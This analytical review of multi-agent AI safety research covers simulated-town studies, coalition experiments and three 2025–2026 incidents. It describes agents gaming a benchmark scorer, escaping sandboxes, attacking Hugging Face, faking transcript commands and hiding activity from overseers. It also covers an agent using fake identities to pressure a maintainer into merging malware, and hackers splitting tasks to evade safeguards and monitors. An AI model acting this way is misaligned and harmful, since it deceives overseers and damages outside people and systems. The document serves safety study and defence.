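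*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) offers a possible explanation. A planning agent can divide a harmful task without judging whether it is safe, and each specialist agent then sees only a part that looks harmless. Models that would refuse the whole task may therefore carry it out in pieces. In Wang and Mannby's tests, by contrast, the reading agent had access to all the evidence it needed.

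The company also can't rely on specialists to refuse harmful tasks, because a specialist can recognise the harm only if it sees enough of the task. If the planner assumes that the specialists will check, and the specialists assume that the planner has checked, no one checks whether the task as a whole is harmful.

The safest way to connect agents also depends on the task. A star, in which one central agent communicates with all the others, was the riskiest layout in a test of web-browsing agents. In separate tests of code-writing agents and computer-operating agents, the star was the safest multi-agent layout and a chain was the riskiest.

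### Agents that behave differently in company

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, studied longer interactions. They ran five simulated towns for 15 days each, with ten agents per town. Four towns used a single model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. The roles, rules, tools and starting conditions were the same in every town. The table shows how often agents committed violence, theft or arson, as a share of all their actions:

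| Model | Town with only that model | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

The study compares agents living among copies of themselves with agents living in a mixed town. No agent lived alone, so it doesn't compare a group with a single agent. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it. They emphasise that agents that kept the rules among copies of themselves broke some in the mixed town. But the increase in rule-breaking for Claude comes from three acts by one agent. The decrease for Grok is much larger, so the table gives more evidence that living among different models can improve behaviour than that it can worsen it.

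Even this evidence is weak. The mixed town had only two or three agents per model, and one Grok agent committed nine of the ten Grok violations. The researchers ran each town several times and report consistent overall patterns, but published numbers from only one run of each. The Grok town also lost all its agents within four days, so its rate covers a much shorter period than the mixed town's.

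The Claude town had no violence, theft or arson, but it had the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, agents asked others for credits while falsely claiming to have none left. The two Claude agents in the mixed town were responsible for none of its 12 confirmed deceptions, although at the Claude town's rate per agent they would have been responsible for about four.

Researchers could measure how neighbours affect an agent more reliably by running many copies of one town and replacing a single agent's neighbours in half of them. They could also let each agent act with scripted neighbours who behave the same way in every run. This would show whether the agent changes its own behaviour or different neighbours give it more opportunities to break the rules.

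### Whether agents form stable groups

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) asked whether agents settle into teams. Six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, divided themselves into teams to answer a question. In each round, one agent could switch teams. The researchers called the teams stable if no single agent would choose to switch, and unstable if agents were still switching after 30 rounds.

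They ran 400 trials in each of six conditions:

| How the agents chose teams | Stable results |
|---|---|
| At random | 28.3% |
| Simple question about which team they preferred | 41.8% |
| Joining the team with the highest immediate value per member | 52.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% |
| Majority vote over several rounds of reasoning | 62.7% |
| Prompt about skills, expected results and coordination costs | 73.2% |

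With the last prompt, the mixed group's teams answered 81% of questions correctly, compared with 68% to 76% for groups built from one model. But the mixed group was less stable than the all-GPT-4 and all-Claude groups.

The study shows less about whether the teams benefited their members. The paper's formula defines an agent's payoff as its team's value divided by the number of members. With the published skill scores, every agent would get at least 0.51 alone, but no team would give its members more than about 0.19 each, so agents choosing by this formula would all work alone. The stability rates describe whether the agents' stated preferences settled, and those preferences may differ from what served the agents best.

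A team's stability also does not show how much power it has. A stable team may be unable to force anything that its members could not force separately, and agents who could move money together may never form a team. The test covers only one agent switching at a time, so it would miss two agents who both wanted to leave and form a new team. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may choose more consistently.

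### Acting at once and acting in turn

Guo and colleagues let only one agent switch at a time, so their study does not show what happens when several switch at once. *DPBench* (2026) runs the same task both ways. It uses the dining philosophers problem, a standard example in computer science. Agents sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat.

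In simultaneous mode, if two agents reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered agent gets it. In sequential mode, the agents act one at a time in a fixed order.

Identical agents that make identical choices can deadlock in simultaneous mode. If each takes the fork on its left, every agent holds one fork and none can eat. In sequential mode, the last agent can see that the fork on its right is taken and leave the one on its left for its neighbour, who can then eat.

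But this difference concerns information and coordination, not power. In either mode, any agent can prevent the deadlock by taking no fork, and the group can avoid it by agreeing on a plan. The order changes what the last agent knows when it decides. Comparing deadlock rates between the two modes would therefore not test the theorems about how move order affects power.

None of the experiments in this section isolates that effect. One that did could use matching pennies, with the same models, instructions, rules and number of calls in three conditions:

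1. The agents choose at the same time.
2. The agents choose one after the other, but the second does not see the first one's choice.
3. The agents choose one after the other, and the second sees the first one's choice.

In theory, the first two conditions are the same game, and only the third lets a player guarantee a win. If the second player won much more often in condition 3 than in condition 2, the cause would be seeing the first player's choice, not just going second.

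The researchers should run the transfer example in the same three conditions. If they record only whether the money leaves, every coalition has the same powers whatever order the agents act in, so any difference in results must come from the agents' behaviour. They could get a single-agent baseline by pairing each agent with a scripted partner that makes every possible choice. They could then test whether the single-agent results predict the group's results equally well when agents act simultaneously and when they take turns.

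## Incidents and testing rules for deployed agents

In August 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on how AI systems cooperate, reviewed three incidents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson concludes from them that safety properties often fail to compose, meaning a group of agents can lack a safety property that each member has.

An incident is an example of this only if each agent would have passed some check alone and the group still caused or attempted harm. By that standard, the espionage campaign is the clearest example of the three.

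| | Attack on Hugging Face | Attack on an open-source project | GTG-1002 espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | internal test at OpenAI | test by a UK government institute | hackers using a commercial product |
| Agents | about 700 | one | several |
| Order of moves | at the same time, but reading one another's messages | one agent working alone | one agent divides the work, then others do it |
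| Did single agents openly misbehave? | yes | yes | no, each subtask looked harmless |
| Could a check on single agents have caught it? | mostly | yes | probably not |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment. According to OpenAI, no model has solved 198 of the tasks, and some may be impossible.

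Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They noticed that all the isolated environments fetched software from the same internal server, and they began leaving messages for one another there. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started used this message board, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents mainly aimed to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They ran their own code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

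The agents ran at the same time, but each could read what others had tried before choosing its next action. One agent found working login credentials and posted them. A day later it found a way to make Hugging Face's server return private data. After another agent reproduced the method and posted the result, hundreds of agents stopped their own tasks and joined in. The theorems about a single simultaneous move are therefore a poor description of this group.

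Much of the misbehaviour showed up in single agents. In May, four days before the first request for help appeared on the board, an agent in training tried to break into the shared server because it could not reach the files its task required. In July, two agents separately took control of the machine that ran their test environment, and one of them then got onto the internet. OpenAI found that such probing had become more common during training, which had sometimes rewarded it.

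OpenAI had switched off these agents' cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do, and had left out the instructions and the automatic reviewer that it uses in its products. The incident is therefore not a case of agents passing a check that then failed to carry over to the group. When OpenAI later ran the reviewer on records of the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. These are the company's own estimates, made once it knew what to look for, but the reviewer flagged those actions while looking at only one agent at a time.

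Testing the agents separately would have missed some of what the group could do. Wijk and colleagues list several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For example, an agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it cannot see how the scorer treats that answer and then try again. Agents on the board overcame this by leaving behind small programs that sent information to the others after their run had ended. Others deliberately risked ruining their own task to test an idea. Such an experiment is little use to a lone agent, because it uses up the attempt it was meant to improve.

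It would also have missed the board's influence on the agents. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% joined in. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that none told OpenAI and only a handful considered it. The board's influence could also restrain agents. When one agent proposed contacting a real person through a compromised account, another forbade it and the first obeyed.

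A tester could check for this influence with one agent instead of 1,200. They could give it an impossible task and a message board with messages written in advance, and record whether it joins in, ignores the board or reports it. This would still check a single agent, but it would include the kind of message other agents might send.

### The open-source maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models for the British government. Later in July 2026 it gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. The models had open internet access and ran without their developers' filters against cyber misuse. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)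 confirms. The other involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst incident, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. It then used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

Anderson introduces this as a case in which agents "coordinated while pressuring an open-source maintainer to merge malware". But the supposed colleague who vouched for the code was the same agent, using a second account it had created to pose as another person, according to AISI's technical report (quoted in Willison 2026). Agents did cooperate elsewhere in the test, where one left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and later agents reused its accounts. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* places this cooperation in a separate run from the attack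 on the maintainer.

The most serious act needed only one agent, which tried to play two roles. In the transfer example, this would be a requester that opens a second account and approves its own request. A two-signature rule does not protect against an agent that can produce both signatures. The attack failed, however many accounts vouched for it, because the decision stayed with a person whose approval the agent could not fake.

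Testing agents individually could have revealed the problem. After the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them, one at a time (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, four other models in 8% or fewer, and two never did.

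Asking the model about its plans would have been a much worse test. The researchers took the agent's summary of its work from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more evidence they added, the more often Mythos 5 correctly answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. Yet when it resumed the task with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

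Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often in the simulated scenarios. They also recognised much more often that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

### The espionage campaign

The third incident involved people who intended harm from the start. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers misused the company's AI model, Claude. Underhill (2025) reports in *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* that Anthropic found the operation in September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. AI did up to 90% of the intrusion work. The hackers ran several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about 30 organisations, according to *GTG-1002*, an online summary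 of the case.

According to Anderson, the hackers got past the safeguards by having Claude divide the operation into subtasks that looked harmless, which other copies of Claude then carried out. In this turn-based arrangement, the later agents see little of what came before. A monitor that reads only one of these agents' records has no reason to raise an alarm.

The agent that divides the work is a better place to check, because it has access to more of the plan, but attackers can avoid that check by dividing the work themselves. A more reliable monitor would connect all the requests from one customer. The agents in the experiment by Patil and colleagues did something similar when they pooled their records to block dangerous combinations of questions. Anthropic's safeguards failed to prevent the attacks, but the company did eventually detect and stop the campaign.

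### The Foundation's lessons

The claim that groups often lack safety properties that each of their members has does not depend on these incidents. Pauly's theorem shows that what each agent can do alone does not determine what a group can do. Anderson also cites a result on corrigibility, which roughly means accepting correction from people. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond show that a group can resist correction even if every member would accept it alone.

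The incidents are weaker evidence for the claim than the review suggests. A single unsafe agent attacked the maintainer, while the many agents that attacked Hugging Face were already cheating and became more capable by sharing what they learned. Anderson partly concedes this, noting that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. It's also unclear how much more capable agents are as a group. In an experiment by Anthropic, a coordinated group of agents found about as many software flaws as agents working separately, after the researchers adjusted for the amount of text processed. Anderson expects coordination to help more in real attacks, where speed matters and agents can use each other's discoveries to decide where to look.

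Anderson draws three other lessons:

- **Failures can be correlated.** If one copy of a model goes wrong in a certain situation, other copies in that situation probably will too. A second copy is therefore a poor safeguard against the first, and Anderson recommends monitors from a different family of models.
- **Groups may pursue more ambitious goals than single agents.** An agent with a large goal has more reason to recruit others. Anderson calls the evidence from the Hugging Face incident mixed, since the group never pursued anything grander than cheating on its benchmark.
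- **Training for one kind of interaction can cause trouble in another.** OpenAI believes that teaching agents to collaborate through an official tool made them more likely to improvise unofficial ones. Anthropic had the opposite problem when it trained Claude to resist hostile agents. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated market, Claude lied to rivals and formed cartels. Anthropic put this down partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out.

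The lesson about correlation matters most to a company whose requester and approver run on the same model.

### Why incident records are hard to learn from

None of these incidents had a comparison group. To measure how much the message board contributed, OpenAI would have to rerun the same tasks with the board blocked and compare how many agents attack outside systems in each version. Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had used the board, so their 90% figure describes agents that had already looked for a way around their task. It cannot show how an ordinary agent would react to the same messages.

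Records are also selective, because somebody has to notice an incident before anyone can investigate it. AISI found its case because an agent sent data through an anonymity network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns other cases in which Claude broke into outside systems during tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Few organisations have the resources for such a search. It also counts only harms, and nobody keeps a matching list of occasions when groups of agents worked together safely.

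Investigators may not be able to trust the transcripts either. The agents in the Hugging Face incident developed a way to make it look as if they had run a different command, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained such alterations. Public incident databases have even less detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers report to them voluntarily and usually leave out sensitive material such as the agent's reasoning. Without that material, investigators often cannot tell whether an agent acted on its own idea or on a message from another agent.

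### What testers test

A test can cover a model by itself, an agent with its tools, or a whole system of agents. The ExploitGym test and AISI's test both covered an agent with its tools. Each run had one agent and one task, and the testers scored each run separately.

Adding up results from different runs makes sense only if the runs are separate. Both organisations relied on that separation, but their agents found ways to affect one another across runs, through a software server in one case and public web pages in the other.

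Developers publish their test results in system cards. According to Anderson, as of August 2026 the only tests in these cards that involved several agents were Vending Bench Arena and a set of basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5. A company could not learn from either whether its own requester and approver are safe together.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how model developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. In *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) of the Cooperative AI Foundation describe it as the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of interactions between agents. They welcome the Code but call it "only a piece of a larger puzzle", and ask for infrastructure that would clarify who is liable when interacting agents cause harm.

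Assigning someone to test groups of agents is harder than acknowledging that groups pose a risk. Suppose the company buys its requester from one developer and its approver from another. Each developer can test its own agent, but neither knows what the other agent will send or which permissions the company will grant. Only the company has access to the complete system, and it usually knows less about the models than the developers do.

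Responsibility can be split between organisations even when only one runs the test, as AISI's incident shows. AISI had chosen to allow internet access, Anthropic had trained the model, and GitHub, which hosts the software project, had to help remove what the agent left behind. AISI acknowledged that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and investigated the model with Anthropic.

Both testers have since changed their methods. UK AISI is restricting internet access and adding monitors that can block an action while a test is running. OpenAI is isolating the services its agents share. It also plans more tests with several agents, partly to make each agent "adversarially robust over non-verified channels", meaning it should behave well whatever messages it receives. That is close to an unconditional guarantee, but a test can only sample the possible messages.

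OpenAI's new rules will also require staff to escalate unauthorised coordination between agents. In late June, almost two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to agents using the shared server as a message board. They decided there was no need to stop the test.
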